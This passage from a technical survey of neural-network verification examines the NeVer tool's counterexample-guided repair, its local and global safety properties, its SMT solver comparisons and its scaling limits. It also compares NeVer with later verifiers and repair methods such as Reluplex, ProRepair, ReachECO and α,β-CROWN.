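If training resumed from the old weights, an example s labelled with the network's own output would have no effect at first. Because the label t equals ν(s), the squared error (ν(s) − t)² and its gradient are both zero.

The added example can matter because NeVer trains a new network each time. Without it, the new network might produce almost any output at s, including one outside the bounds. The label pulls the output towards a value inside the bounds being checked. If that value were outside them, the midpoint test would have ended the run with UNSAFE. Each added example therefore makes the next network less likely to break the bounds at a point where the abstraction could not rule out a violation. This mechanism is only plausible, and no experiment has isolated it.

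Pulina and Tacchella justify this by arguing that the trained network should already approximate the target function well. Their first counterexample shows that it can be badly wrong. Automatic repair at ±0.575 m would have labelled that counterexample 0.484 m instead of 0.17 m, and the new network would have learned the old one's mistake. Checking tighter bounds reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, since a run at ±0.45 m can still add a label of 0.44 m. If the designer knows that the true value never exceeds 0.35 m, clamping the labels to that range is a simple improvement because it can only bring them closer to the true values.

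Automatic repair also discards the inputs that would probably improve the network most. When the midpoint really breaks the bounds, NeVer stops, because training on the network's own output would reinforce the violation. Each of the three UNSAFE runs in the table therefore ended with an input that a simulator or an expert could have labelled for another round of training.

### Limits of the repaired network's proof

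Every retraining replaces the network, so a SAFE verdict applies only to the network that NeVer checked in the last loop, and any later training requires a new proof. The argument that the basic loop eventually proves bounds with a positive margin also no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed network and retraining can change both the margin and the output weights.

Pulina and Tacchella report no accuracy for any repaired network. This is a serious omission, because tighter bounds alone do not show that a network has improved. Multiplying the original network's output weights and output bias by 0.6 would shrink its proved bounds from ±0.575 m to ±0.345 m, tighter than anything retraining achieved. It would also shrink every prediction by 40%, so a correct prediction of 0.30 m would become 0.18 m. Retraining on the 141 original examples probably prevents this, but only measuring the repaired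 network's error could confirm it.

Kuper pointed out that the loop retrains the network every time, which is practical for the robot arm's tiny network but hard to imagine for networks that take days or weeks to train.

Kuper also asked how repair relates to adversarial training, in which developers alter inputs slightly to make the network err, then train it on the altered inputs. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020), which kept the same repair mechanism, describes it as "a sort of adversarial training guided by verification". The comparison fits the manual experiment better than the automatic method, because adversarial training normally uses the correct label.

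### Later training on counterexamples

Repairing networks by alternately finding and removing violations became common. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) include Pulina and Tacchella's method among these approaches and ask whether such a loop must end. In the version they analyze, each repair has to satisfy the property at all the counterexamples found so far. NeVer's retraining is weaker because it only adds counterexamples to the training set, and the new network may fit them poorly.

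Whether the loop of verification and repair ends can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. Consider a model with output θ − x, where θ is its only parameter. The output must be nonnegative for every x between 0 and 1, which requires θ ≥ 1. Each repair chooses the θ closest to zero that works for the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on towards 1/2, each repair sets θ to the latest of these values, so θ never exceeds 1/2 and the loop runs forever. If the verifier instead returns the worst violation, x = 1, the first repair sets θ = 1 and the loop ends.

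Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends for linear models and for single ReLU or sigmoid neurons on a box of inputs, provided each counterexample is a worst violation. In these cases, a worst violation can always be found at a corner of the box, and a box has finitely many corners. In a network with several hidden neurons, the worst violation may lie anywhere inside the box and move when the weights change. They left open whether the loop ends for such networks on bounded inputs.

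In practice the choice mattered less. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for handwritten digit recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. Repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one, though it often took more rounds. On the digit network, a quick search that cannot prove safety was about ten times faster than the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. This supports the suspicion that a faster search might have found equally useful examples for the robot arm, although the final proof would still need a verifier.

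Pulina and Tacchella noticed that their method resembled counterexample-driven synthesis of computer programs. The same approach is now a standard way to train controllers that must pass verification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes it under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It also describes a more direct method, in which the verifier α-β-CROWN computes a guaranteed lower bound on how well the network satisfies a property. Because this bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, training can raise it instead of correcting one input at a time.

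NeVer's flat boxes would not suit this method, because a small change to a hidden weight usually leaves the abstract output unchanged. The gradient with respect to the hidden weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training cannot use it to adjust them.

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train a network to be a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from its unsafe states. Their loss covers whole sets of states and includes every condition that the certificate must satisfy. A loss of zero proves that the network meets these conditions, so there is no separate verification step that could fail and require retraining.

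### Repairs that guarantee the fix

Retraining makes a fix likely but doesn't guarantee it. A guaranteed repair requires finding weights for which the property holds at every relevant input, which seems harder than checking given weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies this problem for piecewise-linear networks, with a limit on how many weights may change. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class for questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?". The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class.

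The problem becomes much easier if the network only has to be corrected on a finite list of inputs and only one layer may change. In NeVer's kind of network, the output is linear in the output weights c_j and the bias d when the hidden weights are fixed, so requiring l ≤ ν(x_i) ≤ h for each listed input x_i gives a set of linear inequalities. A linear programming solver can find the smallest change that satisfies them all, or prove that none exists.

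In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Sotoudeh and Thakur extended this to any single layer. They split the network into one part that determines the activations and another that computes the values, and changed weights only in the second. The output stays linear in the changed weights, but the result no longer has the architecture of the original network. For listed inputs, the method works with sigmoids as well as ReLUs, but the guarantee does not cover the inputs between them.

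The simplest method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses intervals to repair a network over a whole region of inputs. It bounds the values that reach the last layer for all inputs in the region, then uses a solver to find the smallest change to that layer that keeps the output bounds within the requirement. NeVer, by contrast, used an interval abstraction only to check the retrained network, not to calculate the repair.

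The closest modern counterpart to NeVer's repair loop is ProRepair, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, designed to work with activations that are not piecewise linear too. It repeats these steps:

1. Use linear bounds on the network to predict the worst input in each region, and keep it only if the real network fails there.
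2. Find nearby values for an intermediate layer that would lead to a correct output.
3. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent until the failing inputs produce such values.
4. Verify the property on every region, and split each region where the proof fails into two.

ProRepair returns a network only if the final verification succeeds. Like NeVer, it changes the network and refines the analysis in the same loop, but it trains on real counterexamples and divides the input space instead of the activation function.

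Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on 36 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, all of which violated the same safety property. ProRepair fixed all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds for each. APRNN, an earlier method based on linear programming, fixed eight. ProRepair's guarantee covers the property's whole input region, but its loop stops without a repair if it has more than 10,000 regions. Accuracy after these repairs is unknown because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public. On digit recognition, where they could measure accuracy, repairing regions with fewer than ten varying pixels reduced it by at most 0.41%.

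*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) leaves the original weights unchanged and instead adds small patch modules, which it trains with the help of a verifier. This protects the network's existing behaviour, but the algorithm can return a patch without a proof.

For larger networks, the guarantees are narrower. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs Transformers that classify text by changing a layer just before the final one. It solves a series of optimization problems that require correct answers on the failing texts and unchanged answers on a chosen set of other texts. In tests on two models, it met both requirements completely. The guarantee covers each listed text and a small neighbourhood of its internal representation, not a whole region of inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full layer also corrected every text in the repair set, but it generalized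 worst to new attacks of the methods compared.

The strongest guarantees about the repair process itself apply to controllers that divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair such controllers in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method, ReachECO, calculates which states the system can reach over time. If any of these is unsafe, ReachECO looks for an earlier cell where a different action would avoid it, and changes the action only there. Kresse and colleagues proved two guarantees that NeVer's retraining lacks. The search always ends, because the cells and actions are finite in number, and if it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever the verifier's approximation can certify one.

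Kresse and colleagues object that retraining changes a network's behaviour everywhere and may introduce new failures, as Pulina and Tacchella's comparison networks illustrate. They tested this on an adaptive cruise control that must keep a car from hitting the one ahead, giving the repair methods the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. ReachECO repaired and verified all five controllers, changing about 8% of their behaviour. Fine-tuning on counterexamples also produced verified controllers but changed about 97% of their behaviour. Another fine-tuning method, which was given only the unsafe states, produced no controller that was safe in every test. All the experiments used systems with few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge.

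In one of their cases, a controller for a simulated car behaved safely in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not certify it. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, and the verifier then accepted the controller. Kresse and colleagues could not say whether the changes had removed rare failures or only false alarms caused by the verifier's approximation. Like NeVer, ReachECO repaired a network in response to counterexamples that may have been spurious, but it left the controller's actions in all other cells unchanged.

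## Tests on other networks and solvers, 2011 and 2012

The 2010 experiments used one robot-arm task, one kind of property and one solver. Over the next two years, Pulina and Tacchella tested other tasks, properties and solvers. In 2011 they described NeVer as a working tool in an article for the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In a conference paper the same year, they compared SMT solvers on constraints from MLP verification. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extended that comparison in *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*.

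### The tool paper

The 2011 article presents the main verification algorithm and the program's structure, and adds tests on what Pulina and Tacchella call realistic case studies. In their later account of the original tool, Guidotti and colleagues call NeVer the first package to combine learning, verification and repair of neural networks. NeVer trained networks with Shark, a machine-learning library. Any solver that combined Boolean reasoning with linear arithmetic could have replaced HySAT.

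HySAT did not need the boxes, but most SMT solvers could not handle the exact sigmoid. The boxes let Pulina and Tacchella replace HySAT with another solver and test whether it would do better.

NeVer 2.0 still allowed the solver to be exchanged. The first version of NeVer 2.0 had no abstraction-refinement algorithm of its own and relied on the outside verifiers Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify.

### Predicting forces inside a robot arm

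Pulina and Tacchella compared the solvers on a second robot task, in which a network predicts the internal forces and torques in an arm from the positions and velocities of its joints. Matteo Fumagalli and colleagues had studied this problem on a humanoid robot.

A force sensor mounted partway along a robot's arm measures the combined force from the arm's own weight and motion (the internal force) and from any contact with a person or an object. To detect contact, the robot subtracts the network's prediction of the internal force from the sensor reading. If the sensor reads 12 newtons and the network predicts 9, the robot attributes 3 newtons to contact. But if the true internal force was 12, nothing touched the arm, and the network's error has caused a false detection. An error in the other direction could hide a real contact.

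This is a more convincing use of a neural network than the PUMA arm. As Kuper objected, the position of a rigid arm follows from geometry alone. Internal forces also depend on masses and friction, which are hard to know exactly, so a learned model may be useful. Fumagalli and colleagues compared learned models with an analytical one for this reason.

Fixed output bounds are a weak requirement for such a network. They have to be wide enough for the arm's heaviest loads and fastest movements, so they allow large errors when the arm is nearly still.

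### Local safety

Local safety asks that inputs close to a training example give outputs close to that example's. Let s be a training input and t its label, and choose two tolerances, δ for the inputs and ε for the output. The property then reads:

for every x in I, if |x_i − s_i| ≤ δ for every i, then |ν(x) − t| ≤ ε.

The condition on x describes a small box around s. It consists of two linear inequalities per input, so a linear solver can use it directly. A straight-line distance would involve squares, which a linear solver cannot handle.

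Leofante and colleagues class both local safety and fixed bounds as invariance properties. Such a property holds if every input that satisfies one condition produces an output that satisfies another. NeVer can therefore check either kind by changing only the constraints on the input and output.

The toy network ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x) illustrates local safety at a training example with s = 0.4 and t = 0.09. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the output must stay between 0.04 and 0.14 for every x from 0.3 to 0.5. The network's outputs on that interval range from 0.071 to 0.109, so it is locally safe at this example. An output of −0.15 at x = 0.4 would violate this requirement but satisfy the fixed bounds of ±0.2.

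Local safety tests accuracy as well as range, so Kuper's clamp cannot guarantee it. A network that always outputs zero stays within the fixed bounds but fails local safety at any example whose label is more than ε from zero.

If the network's output at a training example s differs from the label t by more than ε, the network fails at s itself, however small δ is. Replacing t with the network's own output ν(s) would remove that failure, but the property would then test only whether the output is steady near s, so a network with a wrong but steady output could pass.

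A local check also involves fewer boxes. For the toy network, p = 0.05 is small enough to prove the property above. The first weighted sum lies between 0.6 and 1 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so of the 178 boxes for each neuron, the check uses only nine for the first and five for the second.

Local safety proofs cover little of the input domain. If δ is 5% of each joint's range in the six-input PUMA task, each neighbourhood covers a millionth of the domain, and the neighbourhoods of all 141 training examples together cover at most 0.014% of it. Proving local safety at every example would take 141 checks and leave nearly all arm positions unexamined. Fixed bounds give a weaker guarantee for each input but cover all inputs, so the two properties complement each other.

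Local checks later became the most common kind in neural network verification, usually for classifiers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network δ-locally robust at an input if every input within δ of it receives the same label. That label is the network's own answer, which may be wrong, so the definition tests consistency rather than accuracy. At one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the proof time from 14,560 seconds to 6.

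### Global sensitivity

According to Leofante and colleagues, the 2012 paper also covered global sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output reacts to small input changes anywhere in the domain. For example, one can require that any two inputs within δ of each other give outputs within ε of each other.

This needs two copies of the network in the same set of constraints, one for each input. Flat boxes work poorly here because the two copies can take different values from the same box. Even when both receive the same input, their abstract outputs can differ by (p/4) Σ_j |c_j|, the full width of the output interval. In the toy network with p = 0.5, that width is 0.25. The concrete network's output changes by at most 0.025 when x moves by 0.1, so the abstraction allows a difference ten times as large even when x does not move.

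For this property, Zakrzewski's older method gives a useful answer without a solver. His Lipschitz constant for the toy network is 0.75, which limits the change to 0.075. Boxes give a tighter limit only with a much smaller p.

Katz and colleagues had the same difficulty with ReLU networks. They could prove global robustness only for small networks, and they attributed this to the second copy of the network and the large input domain.

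### Encoding the network for linear solvers

The constraints for HySAT are already linear, so a solver for linear arithmetic can use them almost unchanged. Only the constants need adjusting, because these solvers normally compute with exact fractions, and the sigmoid's value at 0.5, for example, is irrational (0.62245933…). Rounding the lower end of each box down and the upper end up keeps the abstraction consistent. The box that starts at 0.5 could become [0.6224, 0.7475]. This would also close the rounding gap in the consistency proof, provided that the constraints use the exact weights of the network in use.

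The solver's Boolean search then chooses a box for each neuron, and a second component, usually based on the simplex method for linear programming, checks whether the choices are compatible. In the toy network with p = 0.5 and the bounds ±0.4, the search might place the first neuron in its upper tail and the second in the box from 0 to 0.5. Then z_1 could be 1 and z_2 0.5, and their difference would break the bounds. But y_1 is always twice y_2, so it cannot reach the tail at 1.946 while y_2 is below 0.5. The linear component detects the contradiction, and the solver excludes that pair of boxes.

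HySAT's interval reasoning can miss such a contradiction when there are more inputs. Replace the toy network's single input with a sum of three, each between −1 and 1:

y_1 = 2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) and y_2 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3.

Suppose the search has chosen boxes with y_1 < 0.5 and y_2 ≥ 0.5, which are incompatible because the second requires y_1 ≥ 1. Interval propagation through the two sums removes nothing, since for any value of x_1 the other two inputs can take values that satisfy each constraint separately. The solver therefore has to split the inputs. A linear solver finds the contradiction at once by doubling the second inequality. Every hidden neuron of an MLP receives the same inputs, so there was good reason to expect linear solvers to do well.

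Linear solvers have another advantage inside NeVer's loop because, unlike HySAT, they return an exact point that satisfies all the constraints. Every spurious counterexample therefore comes from the abstraction, and a finer abstraction can remove it. The convergence argument for the basic loop assumes an exact solver, so it applies here without changes.

Exact fractions are slow to compute with, however. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex and considered this one of the choices crucial to its performance, though it weakens the guarantee.

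### What the comparisons found

The 2011 conference paper cites HySAT and three solvers for linear arithmetic: MathSAT 4, Yices and CVC3. Its main conclusion is that the constraints from MLPs were hard for even the best of these solvers. Changing the solver had not removed this difficulty, which limited what Pulina and Tacchella could verify in practice.

In the 2012 version, Pulina and Tacchella presented the difficulty as an opportunity for solver developers. SMT solvers were improving steadily, as an annual competition showed, and MLPs offered them "an outstanding challenge". The paper both examined which networks could be verified and gave the developers new test problems.

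Katz and colleagues later ran newer versions of some of these solvers on eight problems from collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons. They also ran Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and integer optimization, and their own Reluplex, which extends the simplex method to handle ReLUs directly.

| Solver | Problems solved, of 8 | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
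| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSAT | 2 | 2,040 s and 9,780 s |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 s |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

These networks are much larger than Pulina and Tacchella's and use a different activation, so the ranking of the solvers may not carry over. The results still support the 2012 paper's general finding and show that the difficulty was not limited to sigmoids or boxes. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* cites the 2012 paper for a similar point about ReLU networks, that general SMT solvers have to work through too many combinations of cases.

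### Where the figure of 20 neurons comes from

Later researchers often say that Pulina and Tacchella's approach reached about 20 hidden neurons. In their introduction, Katz and colleagues say that dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons, and cite the 2010 and 2012 papers together. In their discussion of related work, they give a maximum of 20 hidden neurons and cite only the 2012 paper. The figure therefore belongs to the solver comparison in that paper; the PUMA network of 2010 had three hidden neurons.

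Other accounts give smaller numbers because they describe the earlier paper. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports fewer than 10 neurons for the 2010 networks, which is right if one counts only the three hidden neurons and the output. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* reports six nodes. The PUMA network has six inputs but ten nodes in all, so this figure probably counts only the inputs.

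A survey by Leofante and colleagues, who include Pulina and Tacchella, puts the number of activation functions in the early work "in the order of tens", which is consistent with 20. Such figures can change in retelling. The survey credits Katz and colleagues with 1,800 ReLU neurons, but they report eight layers and 300 ReLU neurons per network. Counting 300 neurons in each of the six hidden layers, instead of 300 in total, would give 1,800.

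The largest networks Pulina and Tacchella tackled had 20 hidden neurons, nearly seven times as many as the 2010 network. These later accounts omit how many properties the solvers settled at that size, which properties they were and how long the proofs took. Difficulty varies greatly between fixed bounds, local safety and global sensitivity, and between wide and narrow tolerances, so a solver that proves one property of a 20-neuron network may fail on another.

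## Why the method stayed limited to tiny networks

NeVer checked the robot arm network, which had three hidden neurons, in seconds, and by 2012 Pulina and Tacchella had reached networks with 20. In 2018, Leofante and colleagues wrote that the challenge for reasoning tools used "out of the box" was scaling to networks of relevant size. Several computational demands grow together as a network gets larger. We can calculate some of them from the definition of the boxes, but the evidence for the others comes from later experiments with different tools and networks.

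### How the boxes multiply

At p = 0.5, each sigmoid has ten boxes. A solver that tried every combination of boxes would check 10³ for the robot arm's three neurons and 10²⁰ for 20 neurons.

The larger figure overstates the problem. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so a choice of boxes for some of them restricts the choice for the rest. The nine boundaries between a neuron's boxes correspond to nine parallel cuts through the input space, and each possible combination of boxes is one of the regions between the cuts. With n inputs and m neurons, the number of regions is at most

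Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(m, i) · 9^i,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For three neurons and six inputs this gives 1,000, so every combination may be possible. For 20 neurons and six inputs it gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁰. That is far below 10²⁰, but a solver that checked a thousand combinations per second would still need about eight months.

A good solver rules out many combinations at once, so this count is only an upper limit. The times measured for the robot arm partly match its growth. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.005, the number of combinations grows by a factor of about 3,400, and HySAT's time grew by a factor of about 3,200. But between p = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the combinations grow by a factor of 5,600 and the time grew by a factor of only 230, so the close match in the other step may be a coincidence.

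Larger networks may also need smaller boxes. The abstract output at a single input has width (p/4) Σ_j |c_j|, where the c_j are the output weights, so p has to shrink as that sum grows. Suppose every output weight is 1 or −1 and the network's output stays within its bounds by a margin of 0.05. Then p = 0.067 guarantees a proof for three neurons, and p = 0.01 does for 20. At those values, each of the three neurons has 126 boxes, for a total of 378. Each of the 20 neurons has 1,200, for a total of 24,000, so the larger network has 63 times as many boxes with less than seven times as many neurons.

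The width formula is exact, but how much this effect limited NeVer is unknown. A wider network may spread its output over many small weights, and if their sum stays the same, the required p does not change. A p coarser than the guaranteed one may also be enough.

NeVer's refinement rule slows verification because it narrows the boxes of every neuron, including those that hardly affect the property. A successor tool provides some evidence that a selective rule saves time. In *pyNeVer* (2021), Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella described a verifier that sets the precision of each neuron separately. They tested it on nine checks of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which they chose because a loose treatment of every neuron failed on all of them.

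When the tool treated every neuron exactly, it proved all nine properties in a total of 1,422 seconds. When it treated at most one neuron per layer exactly, it proved seven, and the nine runs took a total of 148 seconds. The tool didn't use counterexamples to choose the neurons, so the time saved came from refining fewer of them. These were ReLU networks, so the saving for sigmoid boxes could be larger or smaller.

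### Errors that pass from layer to layer

NeVer handled only one hidden layer. With more layers, the width of the boxes in one layer becomes uncertainty about the inputs of the next. We can see the effect by feeding the toy network's output into another neuron with weight 8, which gives

σ(8(σ(2x) − σ(x))).

At the single input x = 1, with p = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Abstract interval | True value |
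|---|---|---|
| σ(2x) − σ(x) | [0.019, 0.269] | 0.150 |
| The same times 8 | [0.152, 2.152] | 1.198 |
| Output of the second layer | [0.5, 1] | 0.768 |

A first-layer neuron has an interval of width 0.125 here, and the second-layer neuron has one of width 0.5, half the sigmoid's range. Only a smaller p can reduce this error, because the input domain is already a single point and cannot be split.

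More generally, if W is the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron and each input interval has width at most e, the neuron's output interval has width at most We/4 + p/2. In the example W is 16, so each further layer of this kind could multiply the error by four, and p would have to shrink about fourfold to compensate. If W is below 4, the error from the inputs shrinks instead. Trained networks can contain neurons of both kinds.

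This is a reason to expect NeVer's boxes to work poorly in deep networks, but it cannot explain the limit of 20 neurons in a single layer.

### The solver and the activation function

In 2017 the verifier Reluplex handled networks with 300 hidden neurons, 15 times the earlier maximum. Katz and colleagues used ReLU instead of the sigmoid and a specialized solver instead of a general one, so their result does not show what had limited NeVer. Other experiments changed only one of these two things.

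The Reluplex paper compared its solver with general SMT solvers on the same ReLU networks, which isolates the effect of the solver. Reluplex solved all eight problems and no general SMT solver solved more than two, so specialization made a large difference. Reluplex's main advantage was that it handled the ReLU function directly. Bunel and colleagues likewise credited the field's early successes to the use of piecewise linear structure.

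A general-purpose solver receives the network as an unordered list of constraints, but a specialized verifier can also use the network's layered structure. It can bound the first layer's outputs for the whole input region, use those bounds to compute the second layer's, and continue to the output. These bounds often settle many cases before any search begins.

The best evidence for the value of such bounds comes from NeuralSAT, which keeps the Boolean search of an SMT solver but replaces the arithmetic component with one that computes bounds for a network's neurons (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, *NeuralSAT*, 2025). In the field's 2025 competition, it solved all 186 checks in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). When researchers first verified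 the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished.

Boolean search itself was therefore not the obstacle. Faster hardware explains part of the progress, and NeuralSAT also uses a graphics processor, parallel search and quick attacks to find counterexamples. But another specialized tool, nnenum, solved all 186 checks without a graphics processor.

The role of the activation function is clearest in a 2023 study in which Pulina and two colleagues returned to general-purpose solvers, this time giving them the exact activation functions instead of boxes. The networks predicted two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine sensor readings. Three architectures had one hidden layer, of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and two had two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. Each architecture had ReLU, sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent versions.

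The local property required inputs within ε of a given point to produce outputs within δ of a given output. There were 30 checks for each activation function, using three values of ε and two of δ, and each check had a limit of one hour.

| Solver | ReLU, of 30 | Sigmoid, of 30 | Hyperbolic tangent, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| CVC5 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Z3 | 26 | not supported | not supported |
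| Yices 2 | 26 | not supported | not supported |

Three of MathSAT's seven sigmoid proofs were for the layer of 16 neurons, three were for the network with layers of 16 and 8, and one was for the layer of 32. The proof for the layer of 32 took 1,475 seconds, while the same check on the ReLU version took 0.045 seconds. All seven used the larger tolerance, δ = 1. Because the data ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, this tolerance was at least half of the outputs' normal range, which makes the property rather weak.

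MathSAT also found no counterexample for any sigmoid network, although it found one for every ReLU network at the smaller tolerance. The sigmoid networks may have had none, but a solver that reasons exactly about exponentials may also have difficulty confirming a candidate, because the values are irrational. NeVer's midpoint test avoids this problem by running the network.

With the same solver and architectures, changing the activation function reduced the number of solved checks from 29 to 7. The study also shows that boxes were only part of what limited NeVer. Without them, and with solvers a decade newer, general-purpose reasoning about sigmoids still stopped at about the network size Pulina and Tacchella reached in 2012. Grundt and colleagues, who put the range of recent approaches at 20 to 300 nodes, also attribute the long running times to the repeated nonlinear activations.

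### Sloped lines instead of boxes

The verifiers that do handle larger sigmoid networks enclose each sigmoid between two sloped lines. For any weighted sum r between −2 and 2, for example,

0.472 + 0.204r ≤ σ(r) ≤ 0.528 + 0.204r.

| r | Lower line | σ(r) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.064 | 0.119 | 0.120 |
| −1 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.324 |
| 0 | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
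| 2 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.936 |

The lines are 0.056 apart everywhere. The smallest single box around the curve on this range runs from 0.119 to 0.881, a height of 0.762, which is nearly 14 times the gap between the lines. NeVer could match the lines' precision only by cutting the range into many boxes, each of which adds a case for the solver to check.

The lines have a second advantage, which matters more. A box gives only a range for the neuron's output, whereas a line also records how the output depends on the input. In the toy network σ(2x) − σ(x), with x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's weighted sum is 2x, so its upper line is 0.528 + 0.408x. A valid lower line for the second neuron is 0.495 + 0.236x. Subtracting gives

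σ(2x) − σ(x) ≤ 0.033 + 0.172x ≤ 0.205.

Much of the dependence on x cancels, because both lines refer to the same x. Intervals lose this information.

The choice of lines can be improved too. Another valid upper line for the first neuron is 0.624 + 0.261x. It is looser in the middle of the range but tighter at x = 1, where the output is largest, and it gives

σ(2x) − σ(x) ≤ 0.129 + 0.025x ≤ 0.154.

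The lower bound follows by symmetry. The next table compares the bounds that each method gives for the toy network in a single pass over the whole domain:

| Method | Output bounds |
|---|---|
| NeVer's boxes, p = 0.5 | −0.856 to 0.731 |
| Best possible intervals | ±0.612 |
| Lines with the smallest gap | ±0.205 |
| Lines adjusted to the output | ±0.154 |
| True range | ±0.150 |

HySAT made more than one pass, so NeVer's results were better than the first row suggests. But HySAT had to search for that extra precision, which the lines provide before any search.

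In a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, explain. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear expression in the outputs of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain, in an expression A·x + c. If each input lies within ε of its value in x_0, the smallest possible value of this expression is

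A·x_0 − ε Σ_i |A_i| + c.

If this number is positive for a quantity that must stay positive, the property holds. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor can do for many regions at once.

Before drawing the lines for a neuron, the verifier computes a range for the neuron's weighted sum by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers, so errors still pass from layer to layer. But these errors vanish as the input region shrinks to a point, because each neuron's range does too. At x = 1, the two-layer example above would give exactly 0.768, up to rounding. NeVer's boxes, by contrast, keep their full height even for a single input.

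If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the range of one neuron, draws tighter lines on each side of the split, and computes the bound again. It discards every part where the property holds and splits the others further. This method, called branch and bound, introduces cases only where the first attempt failed, while NeVer's encoding contains all the cases from the start.

The natural place to split a ReLU neuron is zero, where the function bends, but a sigmoid has no such point, so GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, calculates good splitting points in advance. For each possible range, it looks for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, and stores the result in a table. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound.

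GenBaB works with sigmoids, hyperbolic tangents and other smooth functions. Shi and colleagues report the largest gains for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, branching raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%. They credit Henriksen and Lomuscio with applying branching to S-shaped activations earlier, in 2020.

### Sigmoid networks in the 2025 competition

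GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition ahead of NeuralSAT. Four of the competition's 25 benchmarks contained sigmoids:

- Dist Shift joins a network that distorts images of handwritten digits to one that classifies them, and asks whether the classification stays correct.
- NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as a database index. Many of its checks bound the prediction error, much as Zakrzewski did for networks that replaced look-up tables.
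- ml4acopf concerns predictions for electrical power grids. Its sigmoids belong to the part that calculates how far a prediction violates physical limits.
- Yolo is a small object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels.

The table shows how many checks four of the tools solved, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Checks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
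|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dist Shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 54 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | 17 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | 17 |
| Yolo | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 | 71 |

The robot-arm network had 25 parameters, compared with 342,000 to 855,000 for the networks in Dist Shift and up to 37 million for those in NN4Sys. Some caution is warranted about NNV's lead on Yolo, because the tool includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

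These figures overstate the progress on NeVer's original problem. All four benchmarks combine sigmoids with ReLUs, so none tests a purely sigmoid network. Many checks also cover a small region. A Dist Shift network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are presumably the digit's pixels, which each check holds fixed. Only eight inputs can then vary, slightly more than the robot arm's six. If the distorting network ends with one sigmoid per pixel, as such networks often do, the check still involves 784 sigmoids, about 39 times the 2012 maximum.

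Other benchmarks are closer in structure to NeVer's task, though their networks use only ReLUs. In TLL Verify Bench, each network has two inputs and one output, and the task is to check whether the output stays on one side of a given number for every input in a large square, which is half of NeVer's safety property. The networks have at least 17,000 parameters, many of them zero, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA each solved all 32 checks. In safeNLP, the networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 checks, with a limit of 20 seconds for each.

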